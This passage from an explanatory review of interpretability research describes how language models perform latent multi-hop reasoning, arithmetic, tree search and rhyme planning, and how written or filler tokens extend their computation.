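Larger models recalled the bridge entity more reliably but did not use it more reliably. Both hops succeeded for about 40 percent of prompts, compared with 25 percent expected by chance. This rate varied widely between relations. When the researchers changed the subject, such as the song, both hops succeeded in the 70B model for more than 64 percent of prompts in 12 of the 52 combinations of relations.

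These rates don't measure how often a model answers by reasoning. The tests count only the direction of a change, so a tiny rise in C counts as much as a large one. But Yang and colleagues looked at one layer and one token at a time, so a model that spreads the steps over several layers would score lower than it should.

### Ruling out shortcuts

Suppose a prompt asks which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. The bridge entity is 1984, and the answer is the United States. But Johansson is American, so a model could get the right answer from her nationality without knowing when she was born.

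One precaution is to remove parts of a question and check whether the model still gives the same answer. Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024), in *Hopping Too Late*, used prompts such as "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is", where the bridge entity is John Lennon and the answer is Yoko Ono. They discarded a prompt if the model also gave the answer after a shortened version, such as "The spouse of the performer is" or "The spouse of Imagine is".

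Shortcuts can account for much of a model's apparent ability. When Yang's group removed questions open to shortcuts in a 2025 follow-up, performance fell by nearly a factor of three, according to *Opening the Black Box*, a survey of research on multi-step reasoning by Pan, Liang and colleagues (2026). Patchscopes also showed that the models built a representation of the bridge entity when they reasoned through it but not when they took a shortcut.

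Invented facts rule out shortcuts more thoroughly. Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024), in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, fine-tuned four models, including Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o, on facts about fictional people, such as "Russ is married to Hay" and "Hay was born in Showing". The training data included 450 pairs of such facts with two-hop questions that combine them. For another 243 pairs, it included only the separate facts. The models learned those facts and could combine them when they wrote out the steps, but did no better than chance when they had to answer immediately.

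The same models often succeeded when only one of the facts was invented. After learning that Kevin's favourite programming language is Python, a model could often say who created Kevin's favourite programming language. Models also succeeded with two invented facts when both appeared in the same training document or in the prompt. Their failure to combine two invented facts learned separately therefore doesn't show that language models can't do latent reasoning.

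Newer models do much better on real facts. *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning* (Greenblatt, 2026) tests models on unlikely combinations of facts, such as which element has an atomic number equal to Nikola Tesla's age at death. Tesla died at 86, so the answer is radon, and few texts would mention Tesla and radon together. Always guessing the most common answer would be right less than 5 percent of the time.

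| Model | Two hops | Three hops |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 9.7 percent | 3.9 percent |
| Claude Opus 4 | 31 percent | 7 percent |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 60 percent | 34 percent |

With four hops, every model scored at or near chance. The figure for Gemini is less certain than the others because its reasoning mode can't be switched off. Greenblatt had to suppress it indirectly and counted any answer with visible reasoning as wrong, but some hidden reasoning may have gone unnoticed.

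The scores for Opus 4 and Gemini were measured with the numbers from 1 to 300 added after the question. This filler raised Gemini's score from 46 to 60 percent on two-hop questions and from 18 to 34 percent on three-hop questions. Filler gives a model more tokens at which to compute in parallel, but it doesn't add layers, so a shortage of layers can't be the only thing that limits latent reasoning. In another test, Greenblatt put a table of all the possible facts for each hop into the prompt. When the prompt also repeated the question and tables, Claude Opus 4.5 answered every two-hop and three-hop question correctly. It can therefore combine two or three facts when it doesn't have to recall them from its weights.

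### Bridge entities that appear too late

A transformer runs its layers in a fixed order, so if it identifies John Lennon in layer 20, only later layers can look up his spouse. Those layers may be unable to do this even if the model correctly completes "The spouse of John Lennon is", because that prompt names him and the lookup can start in the early layers.

Biran and colleagues studied this problem in six models, using Patchscopes to find the first layer where "John Lennon" could be decoded from the token "Imagine" and the first where "Yoko Ono" could be decoded from the last token, "is". They compared questions the model got right with questions it got wrong despite knowing both facts. The bridge entity, John Lennon in this example, was decodable in 41 to 78 percent of cases, depending on the model and on whether its answer was right. The final answer usually appeared in later layers.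 Blocking attention between the two tokens, along with other tests, showed that relevant information passed from "Imagine" to "is" mostly in the middle layers.

To test whether the failures came from running out of suitable layers, the researchers used a method they call back-patching:

1. Run the model on the question and store the hidden state at one token in a later layer.
2. Run the same question again and insert the stored state at the same token in an earlier layer.
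3. Let the model continue from there, so that the state passes through the layers in between a second time.

| Model | First layer with the bridge entity, right answers | First layer with the bridge entity, wrong answers | Failures repaired by back-patching at "Imagine" | Failures repaired by back-patching at "is" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 8.9 | 9.1 | 41 percent | 42 percent |
| Llama 2 13B | 7.7 | 7.4 | 32 percent | 36 percent |
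| Llama 3 8B | 8.9 | 11.9 | 39 percent | 47 percent |
| Llama 3 70B | 27.1 | 29.2 | 57 percent | 58 percent |
| Pythia 6.9B | 5.4 | 4.9 | 66 percent | 56 percent |
| Pythia 12B | 5.0 | 6.3 | 63 percent | 62 percent |

Biran and colleagues conclude that some failures occur because the later layers lack knowledge or functions that the earlier ones have. The repairs support this, but the late appearance of the bridge entity is only part of the explanation. In Llama 2 13B and Pythia 6.9B, the bridge entity appeared slightly earlier when the answer was wrong. Pythia 6.9B also had the highest repair rate at "Imagine", while Llama 3 8B, where the bridge entity appeared three layers later when the answer was wrong, had one of the lowest.

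The repair rates are also upper limits. A failure counts as repaired if any combination of a later and an earlier layer produces the right answer, and a model with 32 layers has 496 such combinations. The researchers could tell which combinations worked only because they knew the answer. With so many attempts, some repairs may be luck, and testing an equal number of random changes would show how many.

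Balesni and colleagues tested more directly whether layer order matters. They trained Llama 3 8B to store the first fact of each pair in layers 0 to 12 and the second in layers 12 to 24, but accuracy on the invented facts stayed at chance. If the wrong order were the only problem, a model with randomly placed facts should succeed about half the time without this training, and the training should fix the remaining failures.

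*Bridge Routing Heads* (2026) looks for the attention heads that carry the bridge entity to the final answer. It measures each head's importance I for three kinds of question, standardises the values (written z) and combines them:

score = z(I first hop) + z(I both hops) − z(I second hop)

One two-hop question asks for the capital of the tennis player Rod Laver's country. The first-hop question asks for his country, and the second-hop question asks for the capital of Australia. A head that carries an inferred "Australia" should matter for the first-hop and two-hop questions, but not for the second-hop question, which already names the country. As a check, the researchers applied Patchscopes to the hidden state at the layer of a high-scoring head. When the two-hop question was in Korean, the model generated the English word "Australia". The bridge entity was therefore present at that layer,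 though components other than that head may have put it there.

### Answers that appear before the bridge entity

Most of the evidence that models take these steps in a fixed order comes from two-hop questions. A four-hop question might ask for the capital of the country where the spouse of the performer of "Imagine" was born. The chain runs from "Imagine" to John Lennon, Yoko Ono, Japan and Tokyo. If a model works through the chain one hop at a time, "John Lennon" should be decodable before "Tokyo".

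Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Layer-Order Inversion*, tested this with MQuAKE, a collection of questions with two to four hops. They applied Patchscopes to questions that GPT-J and Llama 3 8B answered correctly, and recorded the average first layer at which each entity was decodable:

| Hops | Llama 3 8B: first bridge entity, at the subject | Llama 3 8B: answer, at the last token | GPT-J: first bridge entity, at the subject | GPT-J: answer, at the last token |
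|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.61 | 10.11 | 4.35 | 8.38 |
| 3 | 4.08 | 4.64 | 3.60 | 5.05 |
| 4 | 5.61 | 4.24 | 5.37 | 9.47 |

On average, Llama's answer to four-hop questions was decodable at an earlier layer than the first bridge entity, which Liu and colleagues call layer-order inversion. The averages showed no inversion for two-hop questions in Llama, or for any number of hops in GPT-J. Among individual questions where both the answer and the first bridge entity were decodable in Llama, the answer came first for 37 percent of two-hop, 46 percent of three-hop and 70 percent of four-hop questions. Some of these cases may be noise, but noise alone would not obviously explain the increase with more hops.

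Liu and colleagues propose a different account, which they call probabilistic recall-and-extract. The early MLP layers recall many entities that fit the context, including ones from later hops, and attention in deeper layers extracts the one that answers the question. Recall happens at every token and uses all the words up to that point, so "Tokyo" could become available at the end of the question before the model has clearly identified Lennon. The probability of an answer is then a sum over paths:

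P(answer) = Σ P(path) · P(answer given path)

A model can answer a question that combines several facts by working through them internally one at a time, or by going directly from the question to the answer. Suppose, with invented numbers, that it relies on the first path with probability 0.6 and the second with probability 0.4, and that these paths give the right answer with probabilities 0.9 and 0.3. The model's overall probability of being right is then 0.54 + 0.12 = 0.66. The model takes a shortcut on a question when it relies mainly on the direct path.

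This account can also explain why back-patching works, since copying a hidden state from a late layer into an early one could strengthen the recall of later entities. The repairs therefore don't support one account over the other.

The model may not use an answer at the early layers where it can first be decoded. With Patchscopes, the layers after the insertion may work out part of the answer themselves. A question about a capital also makes all capitals more likely, and common cities and countries sometimes appear by chance in text generated from early layers. Liu and colleagues tried to remove such cases by discarding the generated texts least similar to the question. Under their strictest filters, the four-hop inversion in Llama shrank from 1.4 layers to 0.8 or 0.2, depending on the filter.

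To test whether the early states affect the answer, researchers added noise to the subject in one run, patched activations from that run one at a time into a normal run, and measured how far the probability of the right answer fell. In GPT-J, patching early layers lowered the probability more at the last few tokens than at the subject, especially for questions with more hops. In Llama, the effect was much smaller at the last tokens than at the subject. So Llama, where the answer appears before the bridge entity, depends little on its early states at the end of the question. GPT-J depends on them more, but its answer doesn't appear before the bridge entity. The early states in GPT-J may also carry information about the subject other than the answer.

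Liu and colleagues have therefore shown that the order in which entities become decodable isn't a reliable guide to the order of the computation, but not that models generally skip the bridge entity. The Dallas swap is better evidence on whether models use the bridge entity, because changing that entity changed the answer, though only for a two-hop question in a different model.

### How training produces two-step reasoning

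A model trained on both separate facts and two-hop questions can either memorise each answer or learn to chain the facts. In *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners*, Wang, Yue and colleagues (2024) observed an eight-layer transformer switch from memorising to chaining.

Researchers created an artificial world with 2,000 entities and 200 kinds of relation. Each entity had 20 facts that linked it to random other entities. They set aside 5 percent of the facts, which the model saw only on their own. They combined pairs of the remaining facts into two-hop facts and included some of these in the training data.

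The model fitted its training data after about 14,000 steps, but up to that point its accuracy on new two-hop combinations had never exceeded 9.2 percent. With about 50 times as much training, that accuracy became almost perfect. Researchers call this delayed generalisation grokking.

After grokking, the model used a two-stage circuit to answer prompts consisting of a subject and two relations. The lower layers looked up the first fact and, by layer 5, stored the bridge entity, which links the two facts, at the first relation's token. The upper layers then combined it with the second relation to get the answer. Even before grokking, the logit lens could read the bridge entity at that token, but changing that state had very little effect on the answer. The effect grew during grokking, long after the entity became readable.

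Wang and colleagues explain the switch by how much each method has to store. Suppose the training data contains N separate facts and φN two-hop facts. A model that memorises everything stores (1 + φ)N facts. A model that chains facts stores each one once in the lower layers for the first hop and at most once more in the upper layers for the second, for a total of at most 2N. If φ is 9, memorising requires storing 10N facts, while chaining requires at most 2N. Training uses weight decay, which penalises large weights and so favours the method that stores less. A stronger penalty made the switch happen sooner.

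A higher ratio φ led to faster generalisation, as this explanation predicts. With a ratio of 18, the model reached 96.7 percent accuracy on new combinations before it had finished fitting its training data. Adding more entities at the same ratio did not have this effect.

However, the model never learned to combine facts it had seen only on their own, even after 2 million training steps. Wang and colleagues argue that training did not push the model to store a second copy of those facts in its upper layers. This makes it harder to find where a fact is stored, because a model may need the same fact in two places to use it in either hop.

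Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, tested the two hops separately in a similar model. The model eventually learned to answer questions whose first fact had never appeared in a two-hop training question, provided the second fact had. It always failed when the second fact had never appeared in one. They also copied the hidden state for a bridge entity from one context into a question that reaches the same entity by another route. As training went on, the model gave the right answer more often after this swap, and its accuracy on new questions rose at about the same time. The model had learned a consistent representation of the entity that the second step could use.

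Zhang and colleagues argue that the second hop fails because learning a fact on its own doesn't teach the upper layers to retrieve it. When the model processes "The spouse of John Lennon is", the lower layers retrieve "Yoko Ono", and the upper layers only have to turn that state into a word. In a two-hop question, the upper layers receive a state for John Lennon and have to retrieve the spouse themselves. Zhang and colleagues trained only the upper layers to do this with the missing facts, using hidden states as inputs and no two-hop questions, and accuracy improved substantially. Reusing the same layers in a second pass also worked.

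This may explain the results with invented facts. Nobody had trained the models to use Hay's birthplace as the second step of a question, but their training data had probably mentioned the creator of Python in many contexts before they learned about Kevin. It could also explain why forcing the facts into the right layers did not help, if those layers had learned to find a birthplace only from a written name.

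Pan and colleagues cite work by Abramov and colleagues, which found that natural text often has too few inferred facts relative to separate facts to trigger grokking, and that adding artificial two-hop facts can raise the ratio enough. They also cite a finding that the training data needed for k hops grows exponentially with k, although teaching the model shorter chains first greatly reduces the amount.

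## Arithmetic, search and planning inside the model

Arithmetic, search and planning require intermediate results, as two-hop questions do, but the model has to compute most of them from the prompt rather than recall them as stored facts. Researchers have traced some of these computations step by step, though mostly in small models or for a few prompts.

### Adding 36 and 59

To add 36 and 59 on paper, most people add 6 and 9, write down 5, carry the 1 and then add the tens. Lindsey and colleagues found a different method when they built an attribution graph for this sum in Claude 3.5 Haiku. The model follows two paths at once:

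- One path estimates the size of the sum. Features for numbers of roughly the right size activate a feature for adding something near 36 to something near 60, which activates a feature for sums near 92.
- The other path finds the last digit. Features for numbers ending in 6 and in 9 activate a feature for this pair of endings, which activates a feature for sums ending in 5.

The number closest to 92 that ends in 5 is 95. The model doesn't need to carry the 1 as long as its estimate is off by less than 5.

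The feature for the pair 6 and 9 works like an entry in a memorised addition table. The model needs such entries because a feature adds up its inputs and switches on if the total passes a threshold. Suppose a single feature detected all pairs of digits that sum to 5, receiving an input p(x) from the first digit and q(y) from the second. Then

[p(1) + q(4)] + [p(2) + q(3)] = [p(1) + q(3)] + [p(2) + q(4)]

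If both totals on the left pass the threshold, at least one on the right must pass it too, so the feature would also fire for 1 + 3 or 2 + 4. The model therefore has to detect particular pairs first, then group them by their sum.

Interventions support the split into two paths. When researchers inhibited the features for a number ending in 6, the model answered 98, which has the right size but the last digit of 9 + 9. Inhibiting the features for a number ending in 9 gave 91 rather than the 92 that 6 + 6 would suggest, so the last digit does not always change as expected.

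The feature for 6 and 9 also fires outside arithmetic problems. In a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, it helps the model predict the year, 1995, which is 1959 plus 36. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced this feature with the one for 9 and 9, the model predicted 1998.

When the model was asked how it had got 95, its answer described adding the ones, carrying the 1 and adding the tens. The attribution graph for this conversation showed the same two paths as before. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the model learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training data, and learned to add through a separate process.

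### Numbers on a helix

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, began with the hidden states of the numbers themselves. They studied GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B on all sums of two numbers from 0 to 99, and found that the hidden state of a number a is close to

helix(a) = C · [a, cos(2πa/T), sin(2πa/T)], with one cosine and one sine for each of T = 2, 5, 10 and 100

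C is a matrix fitted to the hidden states. Each period T gives a circle and the first term adds a straight line, so together they form a kind of helix. The circle for T = 10 is like a clock face with ten marks, where 6, 36 and 96 fall on the same mark.

On such a circle, adding two numbers means adding their angles. With T = 10, each unit is 36 degrees, so 36 lies at 216 degrees and 59 at 324. The total is 540 degrees, or one full turn plus 180, which is the mark for 5. With T = 100, the same calculation gives 95, but neighbouring numbers are only 3.6 degrees apart, so a small error changes the answer. The small circles can correct the last digit, much as the second path does in Claude 3.5 Haiku. A model could compute the new position with the identity

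cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y

where x and y are the angles of the two numbers.

To test whether the models use the helix, Kantamneni and Tegmark ran a sum with a different first number, such as 12 + 59, and replaced that number's hidden state with the state for 36. They then measured how far the logit of 95 rose. In GPT-J, the average effects at the best layer were:

| Inserted state | Rise in the right answer's logit |
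|---|---|
| The real hidden state | 8.34 |
| The helix | 7.21 |
| The circles without the straight line | 6.83 |
| The directions in which the states vary most, as many as the helix uses | 6.13 |
| A polynomial | 3.09 |

The helix had 86 percent of the effect of the full state. A helix fitted to the numbers in random order had no such effect.

In GPT-J, which has 28 layers, attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, copy the two helices to the last token. MLP layers 14 to 18 build the helix for the sum, and layers 19 to 27 convert it into the answer. When the researchers replaced the inputs to the most important 1 percent of neurons with fitted waves and ablated the rest, the model performed about 75 percent as well as it did with those neurons' real inputs.

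Kantamneni and Tegmark have shown that the model starts with two helices and ends with a third, but the step between is still unexplained. They suspect that the model uses the trigonometric identity, though they couldn't isolate that computation, so "rotation" describes the result better than it describes the known mechanism. The helix also did worse than the directions of greatest variation on integer division, multiplication by 1.5 and a simple equation.

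### A bag of heuristics

In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) examined individual neurons and concluded that models use no general algorithm for arithmetic. They studied addition, subtraction, multiplication and division in GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and the 8B and 70B Llama 3 models. In the 8B model, they found a circuit with an average faithfulness of 0.96. The circuit worked well with only about 200 neurons (1.5 percent) in each middle and late MLP layer.

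Most of these neurons detect a simple pattern. One fires for subtractions with a result between 150 and 180 and raises the logits of numbers in that range. Others fire when the first number is even or lies within a certain range. For 226 − 68, many such neurons each slightly raise the logit of 158. An automatic procedure matched 91 percent of the selected neurons to at least one pattern, although the researchers had defined the patterns themselves.

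Removing all neurons for one pattern lowered accuracy on problems that fit the pattern from 95 percent by an average of 29 percentage points. Accuracy on other problems fell less. The drop was much larger when Nikankin and colleagues removed neurons for several patterns that fit the same problem. In Pythia-6.9B, removing 25 of these neurons per layer reduced accuracy to near zero at every stage of training they tested.

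This account also helps explain errors. Problems that Llama 3 8B got wrong matched more of the neurons' patterns than problems it got right, but the neurons' total support for the right answer was slightly lower.

### Do the two accounts conflict?

Both teams studied GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B, so a difference between models can't explain their disagreement. Their accounts may still be compatible, with the heuristics describing what single neurons do and the helix describing what many neurons produce together. For example, a neuron that fires for results ending in 5 follows a wave with a period of 10, and one that fires for even numbers follows a wave with a period of 2.

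Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, found direct evidence for this in Llama 3.1 8B. They identified 28 neurons, about 0.2 percent of the MLP in layer 18, that fall into clusters, each of which computes the sum for one period, such as 2, 5 or 10. The model uses the same neurons for months, weekdays and hours. To answer "What is six months after August?", it computes 6 + 8 = 14 and then converts 14 into February.

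When Feucht and colleagues patched the state for such a question into an ordinary addition problem, more than 60 percent of the model's outputs were either the expected sum, here 14, or that sum plus 100. Even for questions about months that the model got wrong, this method recovered the correct sum 63 percent of the time. However, they could change the model's answers by moving a state around the circles only if they made the change ten times as large as the state's normal position on them. Later layers may therefore use more than the circles.

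Researchers still disagree about whether this counts as an algorithm. Many threshold neurons could approximate a rotation without carrying out the identity exactly, which would explain both the helix and the errors. Some features in Claude 3.5 Haiku also respond to sums that begin with certain digits, and a few waves can't describe those features well.

Waves in a model's number vectors are weak evidence of arithmetic on their own. In *Convergent Evolution*, Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found peaks at periods 2, 5 and 10 in every language model they examined, and even in how often each number occurs in the training text. An LSTM, an older type of network, had a stronger peak at period 10 than a transformer trained on the same data, but a linear probe could read a number's last digit only from the transformer's vectors. A peak at period 10 means only that the average vectors for different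 last digits differ. The vectors for individual numbers may still be so scattered that the groups overlap. The case for the helix therefore depends on the patching experiments.

These accounts all cover answers that fit into one token. For longer sums, a model writes the answer in pieces and has to get the carries right. *The Shape of Addition* (2026) probes hidden states for these carries and infers carrying mistakes from the model's output. A digit that is too low by one suggests that the model missed a carry, and a digit that is too high by one suggests that it added a carry where there was none.

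### Searching a tree from the goal

Finding a route requires a different kind of computation because the number of steps varies between problems. Brinkmann, Sheshadri and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Analysis of a Transformer*, trained a six-layer transformer on 16-node trees in which each node has at most two children. The prompt lists the tree's links, then the goal, which is a node at the end of a branch, and then the root. The model must write the path from the root to the goal, and it got the whole path right for 99.7 percent of 15,000 new trees.

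The model has to choose the correct branch at the root before it has written any of the path. Searching downwards would mean exploring several branches, but each node has only one parent, so climbing from the goal involves no choices. Suppose the path is A → B → C → D, with D as the goal:

1. In layer 1, attention copies the parent in each link to the child's token, so the token for D also contains C. The model also copies the goal, D, to the last token.
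2. In layer 2, the last token attends to the link that ends in D and copies its parent, C.
3. In layer 3, it attends to the link that ends in C and copies B.
4. B is a child of A, the current node, so the model outputs B.

To test this account, Brinkmann and colleagues replaced an attention head's output with its output on a different tree. The two trees shared only the node that the head should have found, for example the one two links above the goal for the head in layer 3. If the head passes on nothing else that matters, the replacement should do no harm. They measured

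recovery = [loss(replaced) − loss(random)] / [loss(model) − loss(random)]

where loss(random) is the prediction error of a model that guesses. Recovery was close to 100 percent for paths of up to five links, the most that six layers can climb after using the first to prepare the links.

For longer paths, the model also climbs from other nodes in parallel. It stores these partial paths at tokens that are no longer needed, such as commas, and joins them at the last token. Replacing the states at these tokens had no effect on paths of up to four links, very little effect at five, and a clear effect on longer ones. If the partial paths aren't enough, the model uses a simple rule, favouring children of the current node that have children of their own.

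The model has just 1.2 million parameters and was trained only on this task, so a large language model might search differently. The analysis is also limited to prompts that list the tree's links from the bottom up.

### Why depth limits the number of steps

Each layer can use only results from earlier layers. If every step needs the result of the one before and takes at least one layer, a model with L layers can take at most L steps before it produces a token, however long the problem is. Pan and colleagues cite theoretical work by Merrill and Sabharwal on this limit for problems that need more serial steps as the input grows, and experiments in which models with too few layers failed at multi-hop tasks.

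The limit applies to steps that must happen one after another. The tree-searching model can cover several links in one layer by joining partial paths, but this uses more tokens. Filler text may help language models in the same way on two-hop and three-hop questions. Writing out intermediate results allows more of these sequential steps, because each new token starts another pass through all the layers.

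### Choosing the rhyme before the line

A model can also prepare a later word while it processes an earlier token. Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for a rhyming couplet whose first line ended in "grab it". At the line break, before the model had written any of the second line, features for the sound of "grab it" activated features for "rabbit" and "habit", so the model did not wait until the end of the line to look for a rhyme. It then wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit".

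Suppressing these features at the line break changed the probability of the final word, but suppressing them at other tokens had no effect. The planned word also influenced the words leading up to it. The "rabbit" features helped produce "like", which sets up the comparison, and suppressing them led to wording that suited "habit". In another test, the researchers inserted features for "rabbit" or "green" into 25 randomly chosen poems, and the model ended the line with the inserted word 70 percent of the time.

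Inserting a word shows that the model can write towards it, but not how often the model plans this way on its own. Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in about half of the poems they examined. In the others, their tool may have missed the features, or the model may have chosen the rhyme only when it reached the end of the line.

### Does calculation use different layers from recall?

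In Llama 3.1 8B, the attribute that a factual question asks for is usually present at the subject's token in the early layers, while the result of an addition appears at the last token at layer 18. A recalled attribute also tends to reach the last token only in later layers, so this difference does not clearly support the common view that lower and middle layers store factual knowledge while upper layers calculate and reason.

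Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Knowledge and Reasoning in LLMs*, looked for a broader difference between knowledge and reasoning across 24 benchmarks. They measured the share of each hidden state's units that were close to zero in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. In the lowest layers, this share did not differ significantly between knowledge and reasoning benchmarks. It depended heavily on how the prompts ended. When every prompt ended with "Answer:", the benchmarks differed less and their ranking changed considerably.

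Wang and colleagues trained probes to read the correct option of a multiple-choice question before the model answered. On two science benchmarks, probe accuracy rose through the middle and late layers in all three models tested. On a logic and a mathematics benchmark, it rose modestly in Qwen but stayed close to what always guessing the most common option would score in the other two models. The contrast remained when they swapped the prompt templates. It may simply be that a model hasn't worked out the harder answers before it starts writing. They ran no ablation or patching, so the results don't show which layers either kind of task needs.

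Other evidence goes against a clean division between knowledge and reasoning. In the questions about months, Llama does the addition and then converts 14 into February, so a step that resembles recall follows the calculation. The small transformers trained on two-hop questions also had to retrieve the second fact in their upper layers. Calculation relies partly on memory too, since Claude 3.5 Haiku looks up the last digit of 6 + 9 much as it might look up a capital. Particular steps, such as adding two numbers at the last token, do have typical depths, but there is no good evidence that knowledge and reasoning occupy separate sets of layers.

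## What happens inside the model when it writes out its reasoning

If a model writes "Dallas is in Texas" before it names the state's capital, the word "Texas" becomes part of the input, and the model can start looking up the capital in its first layer. Researchers call such written steps a chain of thought.

A model with L layers that writes T tokens before its answer runs through its layers T + 1 times. It can therefore take up to L(T + 1) sequential steps instead of L, provided each token carries the information the next step needs. Attention also gives each layer access to the hidden states of earlier tokens, but only those from the same depth, so a result from a late layer can return to the early layers only as a written token. Pan and colleagues describe the written steps as an external memory.

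### Iteration heads

Cabannes, Arnal and colleagues (2024), in *Iteration Head*, worked out how small transformers use this memory. They studied tasks in which each new input x changes a state s by a fixed rule F:

s(t) = F(s(t−1), x(t))

One such task is parity, which asks whether a list of 0s and 1s contains an odd number of 1s. The state starts at 0 and flips at every 1, so for the list 1, 0, 1, 1 the model should write the states 1, 1, 0, 1. To write the third state, it needs the second state, which is the last token so far, and the third input, which it has to find in the list. A two-layer model can do this in four steps:

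1. In layer 1, attention finds the marker that ends the input, at position 5, and copies that position to the last token, at position 7.
2. The MLP in layer 1 computes 7 − 5 + 1 = 3.
3. In layer 2, attention goes to position 3 and copies the input there, which is 1.
4. The MLP in layer 2 combines this input with the previous state, 1, and outputs 0.

Cabannes and colleagues call the attention pattern in steps 1 and 3 an iteration head, and they found it in the models they trained. Accuracy stayed perfect when they zeroed all attention links except these two, but fell to near chance when they removed either one. The pattern doesn't depend on the rule F. A model trained to copy lists reached 100 percent accuracy on parity after the researchers retrained only its last MLP layer.

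Even these small models, with two layers of one head each, sometimes learned other circuits. A one-layer model could also write correct parity steps, so an iteration head is an efficient solution but not the only one.

### Neurons that hold the current state

Updating the state is harder when there are more than two states. Zhang, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Finite State Automata Inside Transformers with Chain-of-Thought*, trained GPT-2-like models on tasks with 60 states. In the hardest task, the state is an arrangement of five objects, and each input rearranges them. The model writes the new arrangement after every input.

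Activation patching showed that this computation happens mostly in the MLP layers, especially the late ones at the last token. There are 60 × 60 = 3,600 combinations of a previous state and an input, and 60 of them lead to each new state. Most late neurons fire mainly for combinations that lead to one state, and they raise that state's score. Zhang and colleagues assigned 90 percent of the neurons in the last layer to a state in this way, and about 15 percent fired for exactly the 60 combinations that lead to their state. The layer therefore works much like a lookup table for the rule F, with many neurons for each result.

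The models also got the states right on lists combining inputs that had appeared only separately in training, but their accuracy fell on lists longer than those in training. A model trained on lists of up to 20 inputs was right on 99 percent of lists of that length, 87 percent of those with 22 inputs, 24 percent of those with 24 and none of those with 30. The rule for updating the state is the same at any length, so the model may be failing to find the next input.

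### When the written steps are only dots

Written steps might help partly because they give the model more tokens at which to compute, whatever the tokens are. Researchers test this by replacing the steps with filler, such as a row of dots. In 2023, filler did not help the commercial models that Lanham and colleagues tested. Greenblatt's gains from counting to 300 showed that this had changed, and Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks (2026), in *Reading Between the Dots*, looked inside two large open models to find out why. Accuracy rose on all their tasks:

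| Task | Example | DeepSeek V3, without and with filler | Kimi K2, without and with filler |
|---|---|---|---|
| One fact plus a number | Mozart's age at death plus 93 | 54 and 72 percent | not reported |
| Two facts | atomic number of tungsten plus that of carbon | 21 and 24 percent | 27 and 36 percent |
| Two hops to a letter | last letter of the capital of Haryana | 61 and 70 percent | 69 and 75 percent |
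| System of equations | a chain of unknowns, each defined by the one before | 31 and 61 percent | 18 and 36 percent |

Dots, numbers in order and the alphabet worked about equally well as filler, while scrambled sequences helped less. Filler before the question did not help, presumably because the model can't work on a question it hasn't read. Qwen 3 480B improved slightly on the letter task but not on addition, so the effect isn't universal.

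With filler, the token that produces the answer attends much less to the question and more to the dots, which attend to the question. On the two-fact task, the logit lens shows the first number in the first few dots, the second number in later dots, and the sum in late layers just before the answer. When DeepSeek V3 answered incorrectly, both numbers were usually still present but the sum was missing.

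Brauer and colleagues tested whether the answer depends on these states by replacing the keys and values that attention reads at the dots with those from a prompt about a different fact. With 100 dots, the answer to the other prompt rose from about rank 96 to rank 11 in the model's predictions, and the model gave that answer in 13 percent of cases. On the two-fact task, replacing the keys and values at only the 12 positions where the first number was readable had 93 percent of the effect of replacing them at all positions.

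They then tried to recover the hidden numbers and words without knowing in advance what they were. They applied the logit lens at every dot, in the upper half of the model, subtracted the average over many prompts, and added up the scores for each token. A second language model received the 50 highest-scoring tokens and guessed what the first model was working out. It recovered the intermediate values in 82 to 94 percent of the examples that the first model answered correctly, depending on the task and model.

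On the two-fact task, this figure depends heavily on the second model's ability to use context. For DeepSeek V3, both numbers were the top two numeric tokens in only 35 percent of examples, while the guesses were correct in 82 percent. When Brauer and colleagues removed all words, such as fragments of element names, the share of correct guesses fell to 36 percent. All the tasks also have intermediate results that a word or a number can express, and a plan or an intention might be much harder to read this way.

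When the model produced filler dots before solving the systems of equations, the hidden values appeared in the same order of layers as when it answered immediately, but spread over more tokens. When it wrote out its steps, each value appeared just before the position where the model wrote it. A value can return to the first layer only if the model writes it out, because a dot doesn't carry the value.

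### Intermediate steps at ordinary words

A model can also do a calculation internally while it writes meaningful text. Gurnee and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to work out 3² − 2 while copying an unrelated sentence about a painting. In the middle of the word "crookedly", their J-lens showed "nine" and then, in later layers, "seven", although the copied text contained no sign of the calculation.

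They argue that the concepts the J-lens finds form a workspace, a small set of representations that many parts of the model can read and use. To test whether these concepts carry intermediate steps, they used prompts such as "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The J-lens showed "spider", and when they swapped the "spider" direction for the "ant" direction, the answer changed from 8 to 6. Across 50 two-hop prompts, such swaps produced the expected new answer 54 percent of the time in Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70 percent in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. The swaps worked at earlier layers than swaps of the answers themselves, which suggests that the model uses the intermediate concept before it has computed the answer.

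If writing out reasoning stores intermediate results in the text instead of the workspace, a model that writes its steps should need the workspace less. Gurnee and colleagues tested this by removing the ten strongest J-lens directions at each token across a band of layers. Accuracy on two-hop questions fell sharply, to near zero under the strongest version of the removal. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, Sonnet 4.5's accuracy fell much less when it wrote out its reasoning than when it answered directly.

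The experiment's design may exaggerate this contrast. To avoid blocking the model's output, the researchers did not ablate any word among its ten most likely next tokens. When the model writes out a solution, an intermediate result is often about to become the next token, so it is left intact. When the model answers directly, it does not write that result, so the ablation can remove it.

### Backtracking and uncertainty in reasoning models

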